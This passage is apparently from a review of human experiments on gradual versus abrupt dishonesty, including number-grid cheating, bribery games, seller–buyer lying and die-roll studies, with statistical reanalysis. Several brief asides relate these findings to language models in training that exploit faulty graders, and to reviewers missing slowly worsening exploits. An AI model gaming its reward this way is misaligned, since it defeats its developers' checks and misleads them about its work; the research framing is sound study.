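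Ou, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Do Not Commit Evil Even if It is Small*, a review of research on such slopes, apply the same reasoning to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants gave another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. They suggest that more participants might have refused if the instructions had jumped straight from a weak shock to a lethal one. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary the steps leading up to the final instruction while keeping that instruction the same.

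However, the researchers controlled people's payment schedules but not whether they cheated early on. A student who was honest for 25 cents and $1.00, then cheated for $2.50, would count towards the effect as much as one who cheated all along. The experiments therefore show that rising temptation increases later cheating, but they don't directly show that the earlier lies caused it. Comparing early cheats with everyone else wouldn't settle this, because people who cheat for 25 cents may have been less honest from the start.

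This makes it harder to use the result to support the practice claim, which is about the effect of the acts themselves. The experiments also could not detect carry-over or generalization, because cheating still paid in the final round and the task was the same as before.

### Measuring excuses

The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, Bandura's term for justifications that stop people from blaming themselves. People can find a good reason for the act, compare it with something worse, or shift responsibility to a boss, a group or the circumstances. Bandura thought this could happen gradually, with people doing worse things as they reproach themselves less, until an act they once considered unacceptable causes them little distress.

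Moral disengagement is easy to confuse with habituation, but the two can occur separately. Someone whose guilt has worn off through repetition doesn't need an excuse, and a good enough excuse may prevent guilt even the first time. Reeck and Ariely treat the fading amygdala signal in the penny-jar experiment as consistent with both processes. Welsh and colleagues measured the excuses directly by asking people about them.

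In the dots task, they interrupted participants just before the final rounds and asked how far they agreed with four statements:

- Choosing the side with fewer dots is fine if you have a good reason.
- It is fine as long as you tried.
- Occasionally choosing the wrong side is no big deal compared with how grossly people misrepresent themselves.
- Nobody should be held accountable for a wrong answer when the dots disappear so quickly.

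Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.72, which researchers usually consider acceptable for a short scale. The questions are about this task at this moment, so they measure a temporary state of mind better than a general personality questionnaire would.

People in the gradual group agreed with the excuses more, and people who agreed more went on to cheat more. The researchers combined these two findings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose the gradual schedule raises the average excuse score by half a point and, among people on the same schedule, each extra point goes with two more false answers. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of one false answer. If the gradual group gave 1.5 more false answers in total, the researchers would attribute one of them to excuses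 and the other 0.5 to something else.

The evidence for the first link in this chain is stronger than the evidence for the second. The researchers chose who got the gradual schedule, so they can say that it caused the higher excuse scores. But they didn't control who made excuses, and people who did may have differed from the others in some way that also made them cheat. Multiplying the two numbers doesn't remove this problem.

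Because the questions came before the final rounds, the lies in those rounds can't have produced the excuses. But people in the gradual group had already had many opportunities to lie by then. Reeck and Ariely found that everyone who ended the task with an unbroken run of higher-paying answers had begun that run before the interruption. Some of the excuses may therefore have been made to justify earlier lies. If those lies led to excuses and also, through habit or fading guilt, to more lies, the excuses would predict later cheating without causing it.

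Some participants may have agreed with the statement about the dots disappearing because they honestly struggled to see them. They would also tend to make more mistakes, and in the last five rounds every honest mistake looked like cheating because the lower-paying answer was always correct. This could make the link between excuses and cheating look stronger than it is. It can't explain why the gradual group cheated more, since random assignment should have spread poor eyesight evenly between the groups.

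A more convincing test would change the excuses directly. Researchers could give a random half of participants an excuse before the final round, or make an excuse harder to believe, and see whether cheating changes.

### Putting people in a cautious frame of mind

The team's own intervention comes fairly close to this. It induced a prevention focus, a state in which people concentrate on avoiding losses and harm. Participants completed words such as "secure", "vigilance" and "prevention". They also wrote down an outcome they strongly wanted to avoid and how they would avoid it.

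This reduced both the effect of the gradual schedule and the amount of dishonesty in the final period. Welsh and colleagues conclude that caution interferes with making excuses. A simpler explanation also fits the result. Somebody who has just written about a bad outcome and how to avoid it may worry more about getting caught, and may cheat less for that reason while finding the excuses as persuasive as ever.

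Other research suggests that caution can have the opposite effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* describes five experiments by Shu Zhang of Columbia Business School and her colleagues. In one, volunteers who could win $100 took a rigged knowledge quiz that let them accept a score they knew was too high. They then did an anagram task while the researchers secretly watched for more blatant cheating. Volunteers with a strong prevention focus were no more likely to cheat on the quiz, but those who did were more likely to cheat again. Zhang attributes this to cautious people's preference for keeping to the status quo, which one unethical decision is enough to establish.

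The two findings may be compatible. Zhang measured how cautious people usually are, at least in the quiz experiment, while Welsh and colleagues made people cautious for a few minutes and had them think about a specific danger. A temporary reminder may interrupt a pattern that a cautious temperament would preserve. But the difference makes it hard to recommend caution as a general remedy for people who have already started to cheat.

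Zhang's experiments also provide some evidence of generalization, which the rising-pay studies don't. People moved from one kind of dishonesty to another, including from passive to active cheating. The evidence is limited because the volunteers in the quiz experiment chose whether to cheat the first time, and the finding applied only to the cautious ones.

### People who watch others cheat

Articles on the slippery slope often cite Gino and Bazerman's earlier experiments, reported in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), alongside those of Welsh and colleagues. Gino and Bazerman's participants decided whether to accept somebody else's exaggerations, so the experiments tested how people judge misconduct, not whether they become more dishonest with practice.

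Participants looked at photographs of jars of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. In every round they could reject the estimate or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. The jars always held about $10. In the abrupt condition, the estimates were also about $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. In the gradual condition, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates.

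| Study | Participants | What the observer was paid for | Approved, gradual | Approved, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Approving, with a small risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Approving, with a small risk of a fine | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentive | 73 | Approving, with a small risk of a fine | 56% | 32% |
| 3, no incentive | 75 | Taking part | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

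The figures cover the rounds in which both groups saw estimates of about $14 and had to approve or reject them. In every study, observers approved more of the inflated estimates if the inflation had increased gradually.

Greed probably explains little of this. In the first study, an observer earned 4% of each estimate she approved, or 56 cents for a $14 estimate. But she had a one in ten chance of being checked and fined $5 if the estimate was too far off. The fine averaged out to 50 cents, so she gained only about six cents by knowingly approving a false estimate. In the fourth study, observers earned a dollar for each correct judgement, so they lost money by approving an inflated estimate, but the gradual group still did it more often.

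The second study suggests that part of the effect is an honest mistake. After twelve rounds, the researchers asked participants to make their own estimates and paid them only for those within 10% of the true amount. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The slow rise had changed what people believed about the jars, though not enough to make them believe in $14. Gino and Bazerman add that observers in the gradual group decided faster and completed fewer word fragments with words such as "fraud" or "cheat", as if the question of honesty had not occurred to them.

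However, slow change explains only part of the effect. In the first study, approval in the abrupt group rose from 3% in round 11 to 37% in round 16 while the estimates stayed at $14. The observers may have got used to the exaggeration or begun to doubt what they saw.

If these results have a parallel in AI training, it is with the developers who review a model's work and might overlook exploits that get worse slowly. The results provide no evidence about what rewarded exploits do to the model. They do suggest a possible explanation for the rising-pay experiments other than moral disengagement. People may be as slow to notice gradual changes in their own conduct as in other people's, and they wouldn't need to justify changes they hadn't noticed.

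### Has anyone repeated the result?

No published study appears to have repeated the procedure of Welsh and colleagues with new participants. Reeck and Ariely's reanalysis used the original data, so it can't show whether the effect replicates. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports three related studies on when escalation disappears. They used a 20-round task in which any escalation is spontaneous, and one of their comparisons was between pay that accumulates and pay that doesn't.

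The evidence that gradual temptation leads to more cheating than sudden temptation comes mainly from one team, though it covers several tasks and at least 372 people. It may not extend to other kinds of dishonesty, since Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues found the opposite in bribery games (*The Road to Bribery and Corruption*).

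## Bribery in small steps or all at once

The students who solved number grids for rising pay all reached the $2.50 round, whether or not they had cheated before. In the bribery games that Köbis and colleagues published in 2017, by contrast, some players had to offer a small bribe before they could offer a large one. Fewer of them offered the large bribe than in a group that could offer it straight away. The researchers call this a steep cliff rather than a slippery slope.

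### The bidding game

In the first of four experiments, 86 students each played the chief executive of a construction company. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes the rules. In each of five rounds, the student's company and a rival each had $50,000 to bid for a contract worth $120,000. A public official gave the contract to the higher bidder, or split it if the bids were equal. A computer program played both the rival and the official.

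The same team had introduced the game two years earlier in *Who Doesn’t?* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2015), whose payoff table shows why a bribe is tempting. Players keep any money they don't bid. If both bid the full $50,000, they tie and each ends the round with $60,000, half the contract. Neither can gain by bidding less while the other bids $50,000. A player who drops to $40,000, for example, loses the contract and keeps only $10,000. A bribed official breaks the tie in the briber's favour, so the briber gets $120,000 and the rival gets nothing.

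In the abrupt condition, players could invite the official on a private vacation, which gave them the advantage in all the remaining rounds. In the gradual condition, they could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave them the advantage in a quarter of the remaining rounds, and then offer the vacation to get the advantage in all of them. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, which two of the researchers co-wrote, says the banquet gave players the advantage in half of all ties, as in the 2015 version of the game. If every round ends in a tie, an advantage in a quarter of them is worth an average of $15,000 a round, and the full advantage $60,000.

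The researchers set the prices so that the full advantage cost the same in total whether a player got it in two steps or all at once.

### More large bribes on the direct route

Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that the odds of severe bribery in the first experiment were 4.82 times as high in the abrupt condition. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't, so the percentage of people who offered the vacation rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 31% of the gradual group had offered it, about 68% of the abrupt group would have, a little over twice the rate.

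The second experiment was a larger online version that added a condition in which the second corrupt act was milder than the first. In the third, players earned real money in proportion to their winning bids. The fourth raised the stakes further and put participants in every role, so a bribe harmed a real person. In all four, people were more likely to offer the severe bribe when they could do so at once rather than in steps. The result therefore doesn't depend on play money or on a computer program being the victim.

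Nor did players think the vacation was harmless. In every experiment, they rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery or none.

### Two chances to say no

The difference could also arise because the gradual route requires two decisions to bribe. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of offering any bribe the game allows, and decides independently each time. Then 60% of the abrupt group offer the vacation. In the gradual group, 60% offer the banquet and 60% of those go on to offer the vacation, which is 36% of the group. The gradual group's rate is lower even though offering the banquet had no effect on anyone's willingness to bribe.

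This objection applies if the gradual rate counts everyone who could have offered the banquet, including those who declined. Scientific American suggests that it does, describing the main question as whether more people would offer the big bribe after a small one.

If the same share of people, *p*, agrees at each step, the extra decision alone produces an odds ratio of 1 + 1/*p* between the two groups. With *p* at 60%, that is about 2.7, well short of the observed 4.82. To reach 4.82 this way, *p* would have to be about 26%, so that 26% of the abrupt group and 7% of the gradual group offered the vacation. But a sample of 86 students is too small for a precise estimate. If the groups were equal in size and half of all the students offered the vacation, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2 to 12, which includes 2.7.

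The added condition in the second experiment doesn't settle this, because it changed which of the two acts was more serious, while the objection concerns how many times a player has to agree. If the severe bribe came first, a player had to agree only once to reach it, and both the arithmetic and the researchers' own account would predict many severe bribes. If the full advantage still took two invitations, the arithmetic applies as it does to the ordinary gradual route.

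In the 2015 paper's first study, 66 students played a stepwise version of the game. Of these, 42 invited the official to the banquet, and 22 of those 42 then offered the vacation, which is 33% of all 66. In the second study, 119 other students could offer only the vacation. The test statistics that Köbis and colleagues report for the two versions imply that about 66 of them (55%) did.

The paper nonetheless reports no difference in vacation invitations between the two studies (p = 0.73). That p-value fits only a comparison that excludes the 24 students who had refused the banquet. Among students who reached the vacation choice, 52% offered the vacation, compared with 55% in the direct version. When all students are counted, the rates are 33% and 55%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004).

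These numbers are very close to what two independent decisions would produce. If 64% of people offer the banquet and 55% of those independently decide to offer the vacation, 35% of the group should offer the vacation, and 33% did.

However, people's decisions about the banquet and the vacation are unlikely to be independent, since someone willing to offer a minister a vacation would usually be willing to offer him a banquet too. If every student who was willing to offer the vacation had also offered the banquet, about 37 of the 42 students who gave the banquet would have gone on to offer the vacation, but only 22 did. Either the students chose almost at random each time, or having already given the banquet made some of them less willing to offer the vacation.

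The comparison is rough because the researchers recruited the two groups for separate studies and didn't assign students to them at random. Students in the stepwise version were about five years older on average, had first answered questions about how common various kinds of workplace misconduct are, and could not win money from the game. Still, the extra decision could plausibly account for much of the steep cliff, and the 2017 experiments do not rule this out.

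### Why one large bribe might be easier

The researchers' explanation is that one severe corrupt act may be easier to justify than two corrupt acts in a row, because each additional act "poses another threat to one's self-image", as they write in a passage that Jacobs quotes. A player can tell himself that the vacation was a one-off, but less easily if he gave the same official a banquet a few minutes earlier.

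This would explain why so many banquet-givers held back in the 2015 game. It may also apply only over short periods. Köbis told the Association for Psychological Science that people may be reluctant to repeat a corrupt act especially when the decisions come in rapid succession. An executive who gave a banquet last spring might not see giving a vacation this autumn as a repeat offence.

The explanation is still a conjecture. Köbis and colleagues found that players' evaluations of the acts did not explain the difference between the groups, so people who could offer the vacation straight away don't seem to have seen it as more innocent. Scientific American leaves the cause open and mentions another possibility, that a golden opportunity makes people feel they are finally getting what they deserve.

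In Ou and colleagues' slightly different version of the self-image account, people refuse small gains because these aren't worth the damage to their self-image, and only a very tempting offer overcomes their resistance. If so, players on the gradual route should drop out mainly at the banquet. But in the 2015 game, 36% of those who faced the banquet dropped out at that point, and 48% of those who faced the vacation dropped out then.

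In the stepwise version, a player who wants some advantage but feels uneasy about the vacation can also stop at the banquet, while a player in the abrupt version must offer the vacation or nothing. Twenty of the 66 students in the stepwise version stopped at the banquet, and some of them might have offered the vacation if it had been the only bribe available. Overall, 64% of students in the stepwise version offered some bribe, compared with 55% in the abrupt version, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.28). The small step may therefore have made bribery milder without making it rarer.

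The incentives at the second step also differ, even though the total cost was the same. Someone who has given the banquet already has the advantage in a quarter of the rounds, so the vacation adds only the other three quarters. This could make the vacation a worse deal than in the abrupt condition, depending on how the researchers divided the cost between the two invitations.

Finally, the choices available may have affected what players thought was normal. In another of the 2015 experiments, with 259 people online, Köbis and colleagues told some players that almost nobody invites the minister. The odds of a bribe were 2.3 times lower among these players than among players who read no such message. Players whose only possible bribe is the vacation might assume that people usually offer it, while players who are given the option of a banquet first might see the vacation as excessive. Ratings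 of how moral each act is wouldn't necessarily reveal such a change, because people can think something is both wrong and common.

### Comparison with gradually rising pay

Welsh and colleagues found more cheating after a gradual rise in temptation, while the bribery experiments found less. The two designs differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Number grids, Welsh and colleagues | Bribery game, Köbis and colleagues |
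|---|---|---|
| Task | Marking your own work and taking cash | Bidding against a rival for contracts |
| What grows on the gradual route | The pay for the same false claim | The seriousness of the bribe and the advantage it buys |
| Who loses | The researchers who supply the cash | The rival bidder |
| Who faces the largest temptation | Everybody | On the gradual route, only players who have already given a small bribe |
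| What a single act brings | Pay for one answer | An advantage in every remaining round |
| Measure | How much people cheat | Whether people offer the severe bribe |

Probably the most important difference is who faces the largest temptation. Suppose that giving a small bribe weakens people's resistance, so that 80% of those who give one go on to give the large bribe, when only 60% of the same people would otherwise have done so. If 60% of players give the small bribe, 48% of all players will give the large one, compared with the 60% who would give it directly. The gradual route would make those who took the first step more likely to give a large bribe, but it would produce fewer large bribes overall because many people never took that step. With the number grids, nobody drops out along the way, so a similar loss of resistance would show up as more cheating.

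Both results can therefore be true. However, the bribery games don't provide evidence that giving a small bribe makes a larger one more likely. In the 2015 studies, students who had given the banquet were no more likely to offer the vacation than students who could offer it from the start, although one would expect the banquet-givers to be more corruptible.

How long the benefit lasts may matter as well. One vacation helps a player for the rest of the game, so the player has a good reason to bribe once and then stop. A false claim about a number grid earns money only once, so a student who wants more has to lie again. A 25-cent lie may also seem trivial, whereas players in the 2015 games recognised that inviting the official was more corrupt than not inviting him. A first step that already feels like bribery may discourage further bribery instead of helping to excuse it.

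Whether lying escalates can also depend on how people are paid. Wu and colleagues had 76 students report 20 die rolls each. Lying became more common over the rounds when only one randomly chosen round was paid. When all 20 rounds were paid, lying rose at first and then fell, though the early rise is less certain because the researchers required their fitted curves to start from zero. In another of their experiments, 128 students were paid for every round and also received a basic fee. Those whose fee was 60% of their stated ideal earnings told an average of 1.1 lies over the 20 rounds, while those whose fee was 10% told 3.9. Lying kept rising only in the low-fee group.

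Wu and colleagues take this to mean that people stop increasing their cheating once they are satisfied with their earnings. Players who stopped at the banquet may also have felt that they had enough. But accumulating pay can't by itself explain why the results of the grid and bribery experiments conflict, because students doing the number grids also kept the cash from every round.

The bribery results weaken the popular version of the slippery slope in which smaller offences must come before serious wrongdoing. Many players offered the largest bribe available as their first corrupt act in the game. But this doesn't rule out the practice claim, which is that practice affects people who do start small. A better test would let every player offer the vacation, including those who had refused the banquet, and compare them with players who had never seen the banquet. Researchers who train language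 models on minor exploits first can run this kind of test more easily, because they choose each model's tasks and can include the serious one for every model.

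## Lying after the incentive changes

In the experiments with number grids and bribes, dishonesty still paid when the session ended. Belot and van de Ven's *Is Dishonesty Persistent?* (2019) tested whether dishonesty carries over by changing the reward for lying halfway through a session. When the reward fell, participants immediately lied less. Of the human experiments, this one is the closest to repairing a faulty grader during training, although lying still paid a little after the change.

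### A game of sellers and buyers

The first experiment had 138 participants, all from a course in experimental economics at the University of Amsterdam. Half were sellers and half were buyers. In each round, a seller drew a card from a deck of five green and five red cards. Green meant that the seller's imaginary product was in good condition, and red meant bad condition. The seller told a buyer, who never saw the card, that the product was in good or bad condition. The two talked face to face for a minute and a half before the buyer guessed the condition.

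Buyers earned €20 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Sellers earned more if the buyer guessed that the product was good, whatever the card showed. With high incentives, sellers earned €30 for that guess and nothing for the other. With low incentives, they earned €18 and €12. A seller with a red card could therefore gain €30 from a successful lie with high incentives and €6 with low incentives.

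Each session had two parts of six to eight rounds, and sellers met a new buyer in every round of a part. One group of sellers had high incentives first and then low ones, and the other group had the reverse. Sellers got no feedback, and everyone was paid for one randomly drawn round, much as participants in the penny-jar experiment expected to be. Sellers received the instructions for the second part only after the first had ended, so they couldn't plan to be honest in the rounds where honesty would cost them less money.

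### The persistence parameter

Belot and van de Ven write the lying rate in part 1 as

*y*₁ = *a* + *b* × *h*₁

where *h*₁ is 1 if incentives are high and 0 if they are low. So *a* is the share of lies at low incentives, and *b* is how much high incentives add. The lying rate in part 2 is

*y*₂ = *a* + (1 − *λ*) × *b* × *h*₂ + *λ* × *b* × *h*₁

The parameter *λ* (lambda) measures persistence as the weight people give to the past incentive, *h*₁, relative to the current one, *h*₂. If *λ* is 0, people respond only to the current incentive, and if it is 1, they behave as if the incentive had not changed.

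For example, let *a* be 40% and *b* be 40 percentage points. Sellers who start with high incentives lie 80% of the time. After the switch to low incentives, they lie 40% of the time if *λ* is 0, 50% if it is 0.25 and 80% if it is 1. *λ* also covers persistent honesty. If it is above 0, sellers who start with low incentives should lie less than 80% of the time after the switch to high incentives.

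### The first experiment

The percentages below are the share of red cards that sellers claimed were green.

| Group | Sellers | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High incentives, then low | 34 | 87% | 27% |
| Low incentives, then high | 35 | 48% | 54% |

Sellers who had lied for €30 mostly told the truth once a lie was worth €6. They lied less than the sellers who started with low incentives (27% against 48%, p = 0.024), as if they were making up for their earlier lies. Among the sellers who started with low incentives, honesty seems to have persisted when incentives rose. They lied 54% of the time at high incentives, compared with 87% for sellers who faced high incentives first (p = 0.002).

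The equation can't account for both results with the same *λ*. With *a* at 48% and *b* at 39 points, *λ* would be about −0.5 for the first group and about 0.85 for the second. A general decline in lying during the session would explain much of this difference, because it would lower both figures for part 2. If lying fell by 27 points in both groups regardless of incentives, a *λ* of about 0.15 would fit all four percentages. But this calculation uses four numbers to estimate four unknowns, so the fit isn't evidence that a decline occurred. To test for one, the researchers needed a group whose incentives stayed the same.

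### A group whose incentives stayed the same

The second experiment kept the two earlier groups and added a constant group of 64 people (32 of them sellers), who played with low incentives in both parts. The experiment's 188 participants came from a broader pool and communicated by computer chat after taking selfies for their partners to see. Belot and van de Ven added a term *φ* (phi) to the equation for part 2 to represent change over time. The constant group and the group that went from high to low incentives both faced low incentives in part 2, so *a* and *φ* are the same for both. Subtracting one group's lying rate in part 2 from the other's leaves *λ* × *b*, the effect of the past incentive.

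Lying in the constant group fell between part 1 and part 2, to 49%, even though the pay stayed the same, which is the opposite of escalation.

It also accounts for much of the apparent overcompensation. Sellers who went from high to low incentives lied 37% of the time in part 2, 36 points less than the 73% rate among sellers who started with low incentives before switching to high ones. The gap with the constant group in part 2 is only 12 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.182). The true gap might be somewhat larger, since the constant group happened to lie a little less than the other low-incentive group from the start.

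A non-significant result in groups of about 30 sellers could hide a real effect. The p-value corresponds to a standard error of about 9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 30 points less lying after high incentives to about 6 points more. Some carry-over is therefore possible, but a large amount is unlikely. The real interval is probably a little wider, because sellers in the same session talked to the same buyers and so weren't fully independent.

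This experiment also gave reason to doubt that honesty persists. Sellers who started with low incentives again increased their lying only modestly when incentives rose, but they were already lying 73% of the time and had little room to increase. The researchers ran two extra sessions with 28 people in which a successful lie in part 1 was worth only €2. Sellers lied on 54% of their red cards in that part, and on 86% under the high incentives that followed.

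Belot and van de Ven point to a similar result in the number-grid experiment by Welsh and colleagues, where two rounds without pay didn't make students more resistant to cheating once cheating earned them money.

### Why the lying stopped so quickly

In both experiments, lying at high incentives if anything became more frequent over the rounds of part 1, then dropped sharply when the incentives changed. If sellers had simply got tired of lying, the decline should have been gradual. In the second experiment, the messages of sellers with high incentives also grew longer during part 1, from about 31 words a round to 41. This pattern suggests that lying can become more common while it pays well and still not carry over when it pays less.

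Belot and van de Ven found no sign of another possible explanation, that sellers stopped because they expected buyers to have become suspicious. When sellers with low incentives claimed to have a green card, buyers who had been through the high-incentive rounds trusted them at least as much as other buyers did.

The researchers also doubt that sellers were making amends for earlier lies, because the drop was so sudden. This argument is weaker, because honesty cost a seller up to €30 a round before the change and only €6 afterwards, so a seller who wanted to make amends had good reason to start then.

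Another possibility is a contrast effect, in which sellers who had played for €30 found €6 hardly worth a lie. This would have reduced lying in part 2 and might have concealed some carry-over. To separate the two effects, researchers could add a group that faces high incentives but draws only green cards in part 1. Those sellers would experience the same drop in incentives without having lied.

### Trends when the pay stays the same

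Belot and van de Ven note that a trend in dishonesty alone can't show persistence, because it doesn't show how people respond to a new incentive. But the trend is the most direct evidence on whether dishonesty grows with repetition.

Reis and colleagues looked for escalating dishonesty in three die-roll experiments. They mainly wanted to test whether people lie less when their minds are busy, so participants also had to remember a string of letters during each roll.

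| Experiment | People | Rolls per person | Rolls that counted for the bonus | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 90 | All | Average report fell from 3.82 to 3.70 (p = 0.052) |
| 2 | 46 | 180 | All in one half, one random roll per block in the other | Slight rise from first to second block (p = 0.14) |
| 3 | 66 | 120 | One random roll in each half | No significant change |

The second experiment tested a possible reason why lies grew in the penny-jar study but not in the first die-roll experiment. People who are paid for every roll may feel less need to lie as their bonus grows, which could cancel out the effect of fading guilt. Reis and colleagues therefore predicted that reports would fall over time when all rolls counted and stay level when, as in the penny-jar study, only one did. They found no difference between the trends. In Wu and colleagues' 20-round task, however,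 the pay rule did matter, and lying kept rising when only one random round counted.

The first of the three experiments is more informative than its p-value suggests, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in the average report runs from about −0.24 to 0, which rules out all but a negligible rise. The other two are harder to interpret because people lied so little, and fading guilt can't produce bigger lies in people who aren't already lying. In the second experiment, reports were significantly above the honest average of 3.5 only when the letter strings were short.

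The letter strings may also have hidden some escalation. Reis and colleagues suggest that strings from earlier rolls could have interfered with memory for later ones, which would have made the task more demanding as the session went on. In two of the experiments, they found that a heavier mental load reduced lying.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which more than 44,000 people reported die rolls, coin flips or similar random outcomes. On a scale where 0 is the average for honest people and 1 means that everybody claims the highest payoff, the average report was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

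On a website that summarizes the research, Abeler and colleagues state that average behaviour doesn't change when people make many reports, up to 60 in some experiments. The graph in the paper's appendix shows no strong trend either, but in a regression there on 4,862 people in 11 repeated studies, reports rose by 0.001 per round, a small but statistically significant amount. Over 50 rounds this adds up to 0.05, or about an eighth of a point on a six-sided die.

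Repeated experiments produced lower reports on average than experiments with a single report, and Abeler and colleagues describe people in them as drifting slowly towards the level of one-off reports. This fits the idea that lying grows with repetition, but the growth is very slow and starts from a low level. People may begin cautiously and relax when nothing bad happens to them. If so, they would be learning that lying is safe, and their guilt need not have changed.

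### Making up for a lie

Some psychological processes work against escalation. A person who has lied may try to make up for it by being more honest or generous next time. *Conscience accounting* (Madarász, Gneezy and Imas, 2012) proposes that breaking a moral rule causes guilt that fades with time, and that people are more inclined to do good until it has faded. In the paper's experiments, people who had made an unethical choice were more likely to donate to charity afterwards than people who hadn't. Donations were also more common when the opportunity came soon after the choice.

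This differs from habituation because, although the guilt from one act wears off, the next act can produce just as much. Only habituation predicts that repetition itself makes people less inhibited.

Compensating for a lie doesn't necessarily make people more honest either, since people who expect to clear their conscience later have less reason to hold back now. *Conscience Accounting* (2014), the published version of the research, reports that people who knew in advance that they would be able to donate behaved less ethically than people who didn't know.

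Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior on future behavior*, pooled 132 results from studies with 14,443 people to see how people behave after doing something wrong. People reliably compensated only in studies that then measured good deeds, and the effect was fairly small (0.27 standard deviations). This makes it less likely that sellers in the market game lied less in order to make amends, since lying less reduces bad behaviour rather than adding a good deed.

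The same analysis found no reliable evidence, under any of the conditions it examined, that one bad act leads to more. That counts against the idea that a single transgression generally makes the next one easier, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of dozens of repetitions, which the penny-jar experiment measured.

In moral licensing, the reverse of compensation, people who have behaved well feel free to behave worse afterwards. An honest seller might think she has earned a lie, so licensing would weaken persistent honesty just as compensation weakens persistent dishonesty. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues combined 115 experiments with 21,770 people. The effect was 0.65 standard deviations when somebody was observing participants and 0.13 when nobody was. After a correction for publication bias, there was moderate evidence for licensing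 in observed people and moderate evidence against it in unobserved people. Licensing therefore probably has little influence in private die-roll tasks, and it can't explain why lying barely grows in them.

### How much weight these results carry

The results are strong evidence against the claim that people lie more and more whenever they have repeated chances to do so. The analysis by Abeler and colleagues included enough people to detect even a tiny average trend, and it found only a tiny one. However, it excluded sender–receiver games, and the penny-jar task is close to one of these because a player gains by misleading a partner. People could also make their lies much larger in that task, whereas nobody can report more than six on a die. Lies may grow only when a task leaves plenty of room for larger ones.

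A flat average can also hide differences between people. If a small group in a large sample started cheating constantly late in a session, the average would barely move.

The evidence on carry-over comes from fewer people, who had much less practice at lying. About half of a seller's cards were red, so a seller had three or four opportunities to lie before the incentives changed, compared with 60 in a single block for an adviser in the penny-jar experiment. Four lies may be too few to form a habit or weaken an inhibition, and a model in training can receive rewards for far more exploits. Sellers also read the new payoffs before part 2 began, so unlike a model they could adjust at once.

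Belot and van de Ven acknowledge that habits take time to form and that longer exposure to large incentives might make dishonesty more persistent. They cite an experiment by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy in which paying people to exercise increased their gym attendance even after the payments stopped. A comparable test of dishonesty would reward people for lying over a much longer period before taking the reward away.

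## The switch from occasional to constant cheating

Reeck and Ariely ran three experiments and examined data from three earlier ones, looking for people who start cheating at every opportunity. The average rate of cheating could stay flat even if some people did this. In each experiment, some participants finished with an unbroken run of dishonest answers, which the researchers call a transition to continuous cheating. But anyone who cheats often will sometimes finish with such a run by chance, so the run alone doesn't show that the person's behavior changed.

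### The dots task

In the pilot experiment, 36 students did a version of the dots task, judging which side of a line had more dots. Each pattern had 20 dots and stayed on the screen for one second. After 100 unpaid trials, the students did another 100 for money, in which "left" always earned 0.5 cents and "right" always earned 5 cents. The researchers told them that the pay differed because most people find the left side easier to judge.

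On 52 of the 100 trials, called dilemma trials, the left side had more dots, so a lie paid ten times as much as the truth. In an earlier check of the instructions, all 29 people agreed that the task was to identify the correct side, and they rated going for the higher pay as very dishonest. The students gave the false answer on 9% of dilemma trials in the unpaid round, presumably by mistake, and on 51% in the paid round.

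Reeck and Ariely count someone as a continuous cheater if the person gives the higher-paid answer on the last 10% of dilemma trials and on every trial in between. They acknowledge that the 10% cutoff, which amounts to only four to six dishonest answers, is arbitrary.

| Experiment | People | Dishonest answers needed | Met the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 36 | 5 | 52.8% |
| 2 | 78 | 4 | 19.2% |
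| 3, earnings on screen | 40 | 5 | 45.0% |
| 3, count of answers on screen | 39 | 5 | 10.3% |
| 4a, players who won money before each round | 42 | 6 | 19.0% in round 1, 26.2% in round 4 |
| 4a, players who lost money before each round | 47 | 6 | 38.3% in round 1, 66.0% in round 4 |
| 4b, penny-jar data | 25 | 6 | 52.0% selfish, 72.0% shared gain, 8.0% costly |
| 4c, gradual temptation | 46 | 5 | 26.1% |
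| 4c, abrupt temptation | 46 | 5 | 6.5% |

### What chance would produce

Suppose a student decides independently on each dilemma trial and cheats 90% of the time throughout. The chance that the last five answers are all dishonest is 0.9⁵, or 59%. This student will probably meet the definition without ever switching, although the requirement about the trials in between lowers the figure a little.

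| Constant rate of cheating | Last 5 dilemma answers all dishonest | Last 30 all dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Practically never |
| 70% | 17% | Practically never |
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% |

Honest mistakes would rarely meet the definition, because someone who misjudges 9% of dilemma trials would get the last five wrong about once in 200,000 attempts. But the definition doesn't distinguish people who become constant cheats from people who cheat heavily throughout, so the headline figure of 52.8% measures how many students were cheating a lot by the end.

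Two other results from the pilot are better evidence of a change. First, the unbroken runs began at trial 41 on average, so a typical run contained about 30 dilemma trials. A constant cheating rate of 90% would rarely produce a run that long. Second, before their runs began, these students cheated on only 29% of dilemma trials, which is close to the 23% among students who never met the definition (the difference could easily be due to chance, p = 0.46). At a constant rate of 29%, even five dishonest answers in a row would occur only about twice in a thousand attempts.

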